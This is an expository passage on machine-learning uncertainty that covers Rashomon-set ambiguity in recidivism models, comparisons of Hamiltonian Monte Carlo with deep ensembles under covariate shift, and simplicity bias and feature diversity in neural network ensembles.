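$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity is therefore the size of the Rashomon set's disagreement region, measured on the training examples. If every model had to fit those examples perfectly, both measures would be zero, and one would have to measure disagreement on new inputs. Recidivism data are noisy enough that even the best linear classifier makes many errors, and classifiers with similar error rates can err on different examples.

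Marx and colleagues give a small dataset of 100 examples, 25 for each combination of two binary features. The label is positive when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, but four linear classifiers each get three right and misclassify a different one. Any two of them disagree on 50 examples, so discrepancy is 50%. On every example one classifier contradicts the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. An ensemble of two of these classifiers covers half the disagreement region, an ensemble of three covers three quarters, and an ensemble of all four covers the whole region.

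Marx and colleagues compute discrepancy by solving an integer program for the classifier in $S_\epsilon$ that agrees with $h_0$ on the fewest examples. A binary variable for each example records whether the two classifiers agree, and a constraint limits the extra errors. For ambiguity, they solve a separate program for each person in the training data to find the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts $h_0$ on that person. The person counts as ambiguous if that classifier's error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the best. El-Yaniv and Wiener's disbelief index uses the same idea with an approximate optimiser. An integer-programming solver can prove that it has found the best classifier, and if it runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower bounds.

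Across eight recidivism datasets, between 4% and 53% of people were ambiguous at a tolerance of one percentage point. For rearrest in COMPAS, where the best classifier had a training error of 32.7%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Two classifiers can disagree on a yes-or-no label only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy could have been at most $2 \times 32.7 + 1 = 66.4\%$.

Marx and colleagues also measured ambiguity and discrepancy in a pool of 1,100 linear classifiers, which they trained by logistic regression with different types and strengths of penalty on the weights. Ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%, so the pool contained a little under a quarter of the disagreement that the exact method found. (This ratio is approximate because the two methods used different baseline classifiers.) The pool excluded most of the competing classifiers because no penalty setting would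 produce them. Marx and colleagues conclude that a pool like this can be used to detect conflicting predictions but not to certify that there are none.

The conflicts affect some groups more than others. At the same tolerance, 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people had ambiguous predictions when the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to predicted probabilities and finds a different pattern for rearrest, with ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. It also finds that the results vary considerably with the performance measure used to define the competing models. An ambiguity figure therefore needs a stated performance measure, tolerance and model class.

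### Risk scores in Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons have used a scoring system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built alternatives from data on about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. Their models add up whole-number points for 43 features. The points cannot be negative, so that progress such as more education can never raise a prisoner's score.

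One study extended the method of Langlade and colleagues to search for accurate models with similar error rates across groups. The solver ran from ten starting models and saved good models along the way. At a tolerance of one percentage point, this produced a pool of 78 models. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two models randomly chosen from the pool agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people.

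Singh and Castillo derived the least agreement that a pool of models can have. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K - r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For example, 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people must agree at least 57% of the time on average. The observed 91% was well above the minimum for this pool because the models tended to make the same mistakes, mostly about people close to the threshold.

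Even within the pool, a small ensemble would miss much of the disagreement. A random pair of models disagrees on 9% of people, while the whole pool disagrees on roughly 30%, so an average pair reveals only about three tenths of the disagreement. The 30% is a lower bound for the full Rashomon set. The solver was minimising differences in error rates between groups, was not searching for conflicting predictions, and stopped before it could prove that its solutions were the best. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some other acceptable model would change the prediction for a given prisoner.

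One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. On the 2019 releases, this was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the scoring models before the search for equal error rates. It did better partly because most released prisoners do not reoffend. Adding more acceptable models could lower these scores but never raise them, so a borderline prisoner's result may depend on how long the solver ran.

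### Substitutes for networks

Nobody can list all the near-optimal networks of a practical size, and exact search over them is computationally hard in general. The simplest substitute is to retrain with new seeds or different settings, but this finds only the functions that the training procedure produces reasonably often.

*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses adversarial weight perturbation, which starts with a trained network and adjusts its weights to change the prediction on a chosen input as much as possible while keeping the loss within the tolerance. It can therefore find functions that ordinary training would rarely produce. But every search starts from the same network, and small steps in the weights may never reach a good network that uses very different features.

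Dropout sampling, which Hsu, Li and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2024, switches off randomly chosen neurons in a trained network. Each choice gives a slightly different network without further training. With 1,000 hidden neurons and a dropout rate of 1%, about ten are off at a time. The remaining neurons keep their weights, so every sampled network uses features the original already learned. If none of the original's neurons respond to the animal in a photograph, switching some of them off won't produce an animal classifier.

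Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, applied dropout to networks trained to copy another model's answers, sampling 5,000 networks at each dropout rate. At rates of up to 3%, ambiguity on a task of predicting whether people had moved house ranged from 40% to 100%, although discrepancy was close to zero. Each sampled network changed very few predictions, but across 5,000 networks nearly everyone's prediction could change at least once. In principle, ambiguity would reach 100% if each of the 5,000 networks contradicted the original on a different 0.02% of people. Ambiguity from a sample therefore depends on the number of models as well as on how much they differ.

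Baltz and colleagues also used Rashomon capacity to measure the spread of the predicted probabilities. For an ensemble, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member gives every member equal weight. Rashomon capacity instead uses the weights that maximize the mutual information, and it is reported as 2 raised to the power of that maximum in bits. In the earlier example, three members gave "cow" a probability of 0.9 and two gave it 0.1, so the mutual information was 0.51 bits. Giving each group half the total weight raises it to its maximum of 0.53 bits, so the Rashomon capacity is 2^0.53, or about 1.45. It would be 1 if all the members gave the same probabilities, and 2 if some were certain of one label and the rest were certain of the other.

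Exact tests of retraining exist only for simple model classes. The 1,100 logistic regressions recovered a little under a quarter of the ambiguity, and the resampled trees usually recovered less than 1% of the good trees. Baltz and colleagues prefer dropout to retraining and weight perturbation because it takes much less computation, but that doesn't show how much dropout misses. One could test dropout and weight perturbation by applying them to linear classifiers and comparing the results with those of the integer programs.

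Banerjee and colleagues report that fairly small ensembles of fine-tuned language models closely matched their reference for the Rashomon set, but they weighted the models in that reference by how often training produces them.

### What a list of features leaves out

Results from these simple classes may not carry over to networks. Xin and colleagues enumerated trees with between 10 and 32 yes-or-no features. For the coupon data, they kept only the 15 features that mattered most to another set of trained trees, so the enumeration missed any good tree that needed a discarded feature. A linear classifier can reweight its features but, unlike a network, can't combine them into new ones.

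Networks build their own features from raw inputs. A decision tree can use the drain in a chest X-ray only if someone has recorded it in a column, but a network can learn to detect it from the pixels. Marx and colleagues measured low coverage even though every classifier had the same 18 features. Networks can also differ in which features they learn, so an ensemble can vary in more ways, but there are also many more functions it can miss.

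## Long Monte Carlo runs as a reference for deep ensembles

Nobody can list the networks that fit a set of photographs, but researchers with enough computing power can draw a large sample of them and compare a deep ensemble with that sample. They draw it from the posterior, which depends on how well the weights $w$ fit the training data $D$ and on how probable a prior makes them:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

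The usual prior treats every weight as an independent normal draw with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}.$$

For a classifier, the first term is the total cross-entropy loss on the training data and the second is a weight-decay penalty. An ensemble member trained with this penalty therefore ends near a low point of $U$. Posterior samples usually have higher $U$, because far more weight settings lie slightly above a low point than right at it.

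### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape. The ball's position is $w$ and the height of the ground is $U(w)$. Each iteration starts with a push in a random direction, which means drawing a momentum $m$ with one standard normal component for each weight. The algorithm then follows the ball for a fixed time in small steps of length $\Delta$:

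$$m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

This ball keeps its energy, so it can climb out of a valley, whereas gradient descent would settle at the bottom. The point where the ball stops is the proposed new sample.

A real ball would conserve its total energy, $E = U(w) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$. The simulated one doesn't quite, because its steps have a finite length. HMC corrects for this by accepting the proposal with probability

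$$\min\left(1,\; e^{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

A proposal that raises the energy by 0.1 has a 90% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 2 has a 14% chance. After a rejection, the algorithm counts the old weights again and gives the ball a new push. A long enough sequence of these iterations, called a chain, produces samples from the exact posterior.

If a weight has no effect on the training loss, its part of $U$ is $w^2/2\alpha^2$, so the ball swings back and forth along that weight's axis. After a quarter of a full cycle, which takes time $\pi\alpha/2$, its position is $\alpha$ times its initial momentum, wherever it started. The new weight is therefore a fresh draw from the prior.

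The gradient of $U$ is a sum over every training example. Ordinary training estimates it from a small random batch, but in HMC the resulting errors would push the ball off course, and the acceptance test needs the loss on all the data. Samplers that use less compute work with batches and skip the test, so they draw from a somewhat different distribution. Researchers use full-batch HMC as a reference because it avoids both sources of bias, though every small step requires a complete pass through the training data.

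### An ensemble of fifty against the reference

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran full-batch HMC on networks of a kind that people use in practice. For their main experiment, they trained a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also sampled networks for the 100-class CIFAR-100 and for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that each of 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, could process exactly 80 images.

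With a prior variance of 1/5, simulating a quarter of an oscillation took 70,248 steps. One sample therefore took as much computation as training about 140 ensemble members for 500 passes each, and ran for roughly an hour. Longer steps would have reduced the computation, but in a test, steps fifty times as long cut the average acceptance rate from 72% to 12.5%. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 iterations of each and kept the next 240, for 720 samples. This took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for the 50-member deep ensemble they used as a comparison.

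They used the statistic $\hat{R}$ to check whether the chains had converged. It compares the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within a chain. If each chain is stuck in its own region, pooling adds variance and $\hat{R}$ rises well above 1. $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images and 98% of those on film reviews. It was very large for some individual weights, but different weights can compute the same function, so the values for predictions matter more here.

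They then measured how often each method's averaged prediction favoured the same class as the reference, and how far apart the probabilities were, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If the reference gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 while the ensemble gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with 16 types of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five intensities.

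| Method | Same class, clean | Distance, clean | Accuracy, clean | Same class, corrupted | Distance, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 86.0% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 72.0% | 0.334 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 79.3% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
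| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.0% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Cyclical sampler with momentum | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 80.9% | 0.194 | 76.4% |

Mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. The Langevin sampler takes ordinary batch gradient steps and adds random noise to each. The cyclical sampler also uses momentum, and it repeatedly raises and lowers its step size so that it can move between regions.

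The deep ensemble matched the reference about as well as the Langevin sampler did, and better than variational inference, a standard Bayesian method. On clean images, its agreement with the reference was within 2.5 percentage points of the agreement between HMC chains. On corrupted images it fell 6.7 points short, and the chains themselves favoured different classes on 14% of images. The reference is therefore least consistent off-distribution, where it would be most useful.

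Both measures compare averaged predictions, which don't show whether the individual networks disagree, so neither directly measures function coverage or region coverage. An ensemble could match the reference's average on every image without containing any of the sampled functions. If the averages differ, the ensemble and the posterior must weight functions differently, but they could still contain the same functions.

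Another test by Izmailov and colleagues is closer to region coverage. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from another source and used low confidence to pick out the unfamiliar ones. They scored each method by the chance that it was less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, HMC scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85. With CIFAR-100 photographs, both scored about 0.86. A detector designed for the task scored 0.99 on house numbers, so even a posterior sample that took heavy computation was fairly weak at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

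### Worse predictions on damaged images

On corrupted images, the HMC average was about six percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble and no better than a single trained network. Izmailov and colleagues had expected the opposite, since averaging over many plausible networks is supposed to help with unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

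Part of the explanation is that individual HMC samples fit the training data less well than trained networks do. The posterior therefore resembles a Rashomon set with some tolerance more than a strict version space. On clean images, averaging makes up for the weaker samples. On handwritten digits with heavy random noise, a trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and a typical HMC sample only about 20%. Dividing $U$ by a small number called the temperature, here 0.001, closed this gap by concentrating the samples near the low points of $U$.

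Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, looked for a fuller explanation. They used two networks small enough to sample repeatedly. One had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. For each, they ran a single HMC chain and kept 90 samples, and they trained an ensemble of ten networks for comparison.

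HMC's losses were sometimes very large. With the convolutional network, HMC fell nearly 20 points behind both the ensemble and a single trained network when the test images changed from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. With a heavier-tailed prior, brightening the digits or adding fog reduced HMC's accuracy to chance, while the ensemble's stayed above 90%. With the larger network from the earlier experiment, HMC was more than five points more accurate than a single trained network on clean images, but under the strongest pixelation its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. HMC was much more competitive on shifts such as rotation, shearing and rescaling.

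### A pixel that is always black

Every image in the handwritten digit set has black corners, so the corner pixels are zero in all the training data. Let $w_c$ be the weight that connects one of these pixels to a neuron in the first hidden layer. During training, this weight is always multiplied by zero and cannot affect the loss. The posterior therefore splits into two factors,

$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w_c),$$

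and the second factor is just the prior. HMC draws $w_c$ at random, as in the example of the pendulum. In a trained network, weight decay shrinks $w_c$ towards zero, just as in a linear model.

Suppose noise changes the corner pixel from 0 to $c$. The neuron's input then changes by $c\,w_c$, which is close to zero in the trained network but random in each HMC sample. With 100 such pixels, noise of standard deviation 3 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the extra input to each neuron in a sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 3 \times 0.1 = 3$. If the noise is strong enough, a sample's answer depends mostly on its random weights and hardly on the digit.

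In a linear model, these random effects cancel when HMC averages over many samples. The samples spread out in the directions that the training inputs never vary in, as the variance formula for linear models implies, but their average stays the same. A ReLU neuron cuts off negative inputs, so the positive and negative effects don't cancel. If a neuron's input would otherwise be zero, its average output across samples becomes $|c|\,\alpha/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is about 0.12 for $c = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Later layers then receive inputs that they never received in training.

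The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data don't determine how a neuron should respond to a difference between them. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The trained network was very robust to this noise, but the HMC average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

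Training on fewer examples leaves more directions undetermined. After training on 50 images, HMC was 53% accurate on clean digits, compared with 66% for a single trained network. With 1,000 images, both reached 90%.

The trained network's advantage depends on having small weights in those directions. Without weight decay, $w_c$ stays at its initial value, which is usually small enough to do little harm. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without weight decay from initial weights of different sizes, and smaller initial weights gave better accuracy on most kinds of corruption.

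### Coverage and accuracy are different aims

The training data are consistent with functions that depend on the corner pixels and with functions that don't. HMC samples include both kinds, but every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay barely depends on those pixels. The posterior therefore covers more of the version space in these directions than the ensemble does, and this makes the posterior average predict worse than the ensemble average.

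The ensemble's answer is better here because specks in the corner of an image don't change the digit. People already know this, but the training data contain no evidence for it. Suppose the engineer with the beams had added a column for cracks, and none of her beams were cracked. The weights for that column would have no effect on the training loss, and weight decay would shrink them towards zero. All the members of her ensemble would predict that a cracked beam is as strong as a sound one. Posterior samples would give different predictions, and this time the differences would be a useful warning.

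Neither training procedure can distinguish the crack from the speck. To warn about cracks, an ensemble needs members that treat the undetermined input differently from one another, whereas accuracy on speckled digits requires members that all ignore it. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a model with a good representation of uncertainty shouldn't be close to guessing on a slightly damaged image that anyone can still recognise. Their measurements support this, because under heavy corruption the ensemble's probabilities were also much better than those from HMC with the standard prior. The main problem may be the prior, which treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the centre.

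### Priors designed for shift

Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior on the first layer. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, their new prior for each first-layer neuron's weights is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

$$\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I,$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. For a pixel that is always black this is only $\epsilon$, so HMC samples nearly ignore the pixel too. For convolutional networks, they computed the covariance from small patches of the images.

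With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on digits and the convolutional network on photographs. For the convolutional network on digits with random noise, the prior raised HMC's accuracy from 33% to 58%. But it did little to improve accuracy under the fog and brightness corruptions. Brightening every pixel by $c$ shifts a convolutional filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, and the new prior doesn't keep that sum small. A second prior, which pulls the sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on these two corruptions but did not help with random noise.

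These priors improve accuracy by making some data-consistent functions very improbable. With the covariance prior, cracks would also have no effect on the predictions of posterior samples. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) instead multiply the signals through each hidden neuron by random numbers during training, which has a similar effect to training on damaged images. Their training objective also rewards keeping these numbers spread out, which simulates a wider range of damage. The sampled networks all share one set of weights, and the aim is for their predictions to stay the same when the input is damaged.

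The covariance prior also fails when the misleading pixels do vary in training. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on digits with ten added pixels that perfectly matched the label in training but not in testing.

| Accuracy without the matching pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
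| HMC, standard prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| HMC, covariance prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

The convolutional ensemble was 24 points more accurate than a single network, so its members must have relied on the added pixels to different degrees or in different ways. The fully connected ensemble gained nothing, which suggests its members made mostly the same mistakes. HMC did better than the ensemble with one architecture and worse with the other, so neither method has a general advantage against a spurious feature.

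The choice of prior also limits what a comparison with HMC can establish. On clean film reviews, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% with three families of prior. On noisy digits, changing only the prior on the first layer changed accuracy by 25 points. A prior that seems to matter little on ordinary test data can therefore have a large effect off-distribution. An ensemble that seems far from the posterior under one prior may also be close to it under another.

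The chains may also have missed important regions of the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues acknowledge that no check can rule out that most of its probability lies somewhere HMC never reached. Even 720 independent samples would have a 49% chance of missing a function with a posterior probability of one in a thousand, and samples from a chain are not fully independent.

### Real shifts and faster samplers

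In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used the published HMC samples for CIFAR-10 to test a wider range of methods. Several methods that sample networks around a single trained one came closer to HMC's averaged predictions than a deep ensemble did. These included dropout and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training. Ensembles that combined several runs of such a method came closest.

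This seems to favour local exploration over separate training runs, but the measure again compares only averages. Dropout can make a network's predictions less confident, and so closer to HMC's, without producing a network that uses different features. Seligmann and colleagues also note that other researchers have criticised the HMC samples because the chains agree too little with each other.

Seligmann and colleagues also compared the methods on tasks with real-world shifts in the data, such as identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations. No HMC reference exists for these tasks, so they could measure only accuracy and how well the models' confidence matched it. Ensembles of convolutional networks were clearly better than single models on both measures, but ensembling gave no benefit for pretrained language models fine-tuned to classify comments and reviews. The researchers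 suspect this is because the members started from nearly the same weights and ended in the same region.

Sampling now takes much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that found it. In one small regression task, 1,000 samples from a single chain predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11 million weights, a recent sampler reached 91% accuracy and a deep ensemble 90%. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct label was 77% for the sampler and 74% for the ensemble. With an image model of 22 million weights, the sampler and the ensemble were equally accurate, and the geometric means were 46% and 37%, respectively.

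These gains in prediction don't establish that the samplers find a wider range of functions. The samplers are also weaker references than full-batch HMC in some respects. For example, many skip the acceptance test. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that the test rejects most proposals in large networks, and that poor starting points and too few samples usually cause larger errors than the steps do.

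They also recommend using ordinary optimisation to find starting points for many parallel chains, and note that in large networks each chain stays within a limited region. If every starting network classifies cows by the background, short chains around those networks may never reach one that classifies by the animal. Sommer and Rügamer name exploring the posterior sufficiently as one of the two main unsolved problems.

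## Experiments with planted features

If a sampling run never reaches a function that fits the training data, such as an animal classifier, the experimenter cannot tell from the run that the function exists. To avoid this problem, she can construct training data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. She then knows some of the consistent functions in advance, one for each feature, and can check which of them an ensemble contains.

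Suppose every training picture in one class is a red circle with stripes, and every picture in the other class is a blue square with dots. The experimenter trains many networks on these pictures from different seeds. She then tests them on pictures in which colour, shape and texture vary independently, such as a blue circle with stripes. Because the features can indicate different classes in these pictures, she can record which feature each network follows.

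On these test pictures, the answers of a network that uses only colour match the colour every time and match each of the other features half the time. Some networks combine features, so the researcher also needs a cut-off, such as 90% agreement, for deciding that a network follows a feature.

| Rule the network has learned | Agrees with colour | Agrees with shape | Agrees with texture |
|---|---|---|---|
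| Colour alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape alone | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Majority of the three | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First class only if red and a circle | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Coverage in these experiments is the share of planted features that at least one ensemble member follows. If seven of ten networks follow colour, three follow shape and none follows texture, coverage is two thirds. The networks disagree whenever colour and shape indicate different classes. If red and circles indicate one class and dots indicate the other, all ten networks classify a red circle with dots the same way, although a texture classifier would give the opposite answer.

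The coverage figure depends on the number of networks. If five networks were chosen at random from these ten, there would be an 8% chance that all five followed colour, in which case their coverage would be only one third. Ten runs are also too few to rule out that training produces a texture classifier as much as a quarter of the time.

### Testing whether a network ignores a feature

A network may use shape even if it always follows colour when the two conflict. Suppose it computes the score $3c + s$, where $c$ is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, $s$ is $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, and the sign of the score decides the label. The label always matches the colour, but shape still changes the score, which is 4 for a red circle and 2 for a red square.

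Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use a randomisation test that can detect whether a network relies on a particular feature. For each test example, they replace the feature with its value from another random example and leave everything else unchanged. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. The network's accuracy falls to 50% if it relies on that feature alone, and doesn't change if it ignores the feature.

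Shah and colleagues also compare the network's scores before and after randomising a feature. In the example above, randomising shape leaves the accuracy at 100%, but half the scores change from 4 to 2 or from −4 to −2, so the network uses shape. They count a feature as ignored only if the distribution of scores also stays essentially the same.

### One simple feature among many complex ones

Most of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets have 50 features. In a linear feature, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so one threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands. A 3-slab feature, for example, has negative examples in the middle and positive ones on both sides, so a classifier needs two thresholds. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to reach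 the best accuracy possible with that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, a 5-slab feature four and a 7-slab feature six.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. They measured the AUC, which is 1 when a network's scores separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when the network is guessing. The AUC fell from 1 to about 0.5 when they randomised the linear feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they randomised all 49 slab features together, which also barely changed the scores. When the data contained one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, the networks used only the five-slab one.

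The networks could learn the slab features, because the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others. Shah and colleagues call this case extreme because the networks did not use the complex features at all.

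The MNIST-CIFAR dataset was built to test the effect on images. It joins handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10, so that every image in one class shows a zero and an automobile, and every image in the other shows a one and a truck. Four standard image networks trained on it used only the digit. Randomising the digits reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while randomising the photographs left it at 1.00. GoogLeNet, one of the four, distinguishes the automobiles from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

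An ensemble of such networks has a coverage of one half. It has no region coverage for images whose digit and photograph conflict. Its members would all confidently classify an image of a zero and a truck based on the zero, although the training data are equally consistent with the opposite label.

Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout, weight decay, and initial weights up to ten times larger or smaller on synthetic data, but none of these changed the outcome. Starting from the weights of a network that already relied on slab features did change it. After training, such a network still used the slabs to some extent, but it had also learned the linear feature. When training started from an equal mixture of these weights and random ones, the network used only the linear feature.

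### Why different seeds learn the same feature

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, the linear coordinate equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and randomly $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones. The other coordinates are noise.

Early in training, the gradient for an input weight depends mainly on how strongly that input correlates with the label. Every example pushes the weight on the linear coordinate in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, the positive examples at $+1$ and $-1$ push in opposite directions and roughly cancel. The linear weights therefore grow until they classify nearly every example with a comfortable margin, after which the gradient is small and the other weights change little. With $d$ coordinates, the weights on the linear coordinate end up roughly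 $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate. When $d$ is large, this happens for almost all random starting weights, so almost every member of an ensemble would learn the same feature.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the result to a wider range of datasets, in which the features are independent within each class. They study infinitely wide networks that learn features, unlike those in neural tangent kernel theory. Suppose only one coordinate separates the classes linearly with a wide enough margin. Under some technical conditions, training can then converge only to one particular function of that coordinate, however many complex features the data contain. Every seed leads to the same function, so feature learning alone doesn't make an ensemble diverse.

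Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, remove the requirement that a linear boundary can separate the classes. If the initial weights are small, how fast a hidden neuron grows early in training depends on the direction $v$ of its input weights, through

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x_i),$$

which measures how well the neuron's output matches the labels. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU.) The neurons that come to dominate the network are those that align with the directions where $G$ is largest in absolute value. These directions depend on the data and not on the seed or the width of the network. A network with enough neurons is very likely to find all of them, so wide networks with different seeds begin by learning the same features.

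Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training on data with an exclusive-or pattern. They therefore suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new distributions, and they report experiments on MNIST-CIFAR that support this.

### Ensembles on unequal and equal features

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of fully connected networks on two synthetic datasets. In one, the simplest feature, a linear coordinate, was unreliable. For half the examples, it fell in a narrow band around zero where it carried no information about the label, so a classifier that used it alone could reach an expected accuracy of 75%. The others were 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly.

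Any one of the 7-slab features was enough to classify every test example correctly, but every network relied on the noisy linear feature and overfitted to its noise. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all classified about 75% of the test data correctly. The ensembles did no better than single networks because their members misclassified the same examples, so even an ensemble of ten gave little indication of its errors.

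The other dataset contained only 5-slab features, all equally simple and predictive. Here, networks from different seeds relied on different features. Shah and colleagues kept the training set small, so a single network again reached only about 75% accuracy. Ensembles of five improved this by about 15%, and ensembles of ten by about 20%. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles in practice may gain accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape.

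### When members learn different features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain how the seed can determine which feature a network learns. They call data *multi-view* if each class has several features that are each enough to recognise it. For example, wheels, headlights and windows can each identify a car. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

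Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of examples show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other features, so it memorises those examples by their noise. It finishes with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

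A network learns one of each class's two features, with equal probability, and its random starting weights determine which. If this happens independently for the two classes, five networks together learn all four features 88% of the time, and ten networks do so 99.6% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for many classes, in which a fairly small ensemble makes at most 1/49 as many errors as a single network.

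Real photographs also show signs of multi-view structure. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ten networks of the same design averaged 71.7% accuracy and differed by only about 0.4 points, but their ensemble reached 76.9%. Heat maps showed that the networks used different parts of a car to recognise it. On artificial data with normally distributed inputs, which lack this structure, ensembles did not seem to improve accuracy.

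Spurious features can differ between members too. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) imagine training photographs in which dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test image is a brown dog on grass. A network that uses the animal's shape and the background scores it 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. Another, which uses shape and fur, gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both networks are wrong, but their scores average to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts dog.

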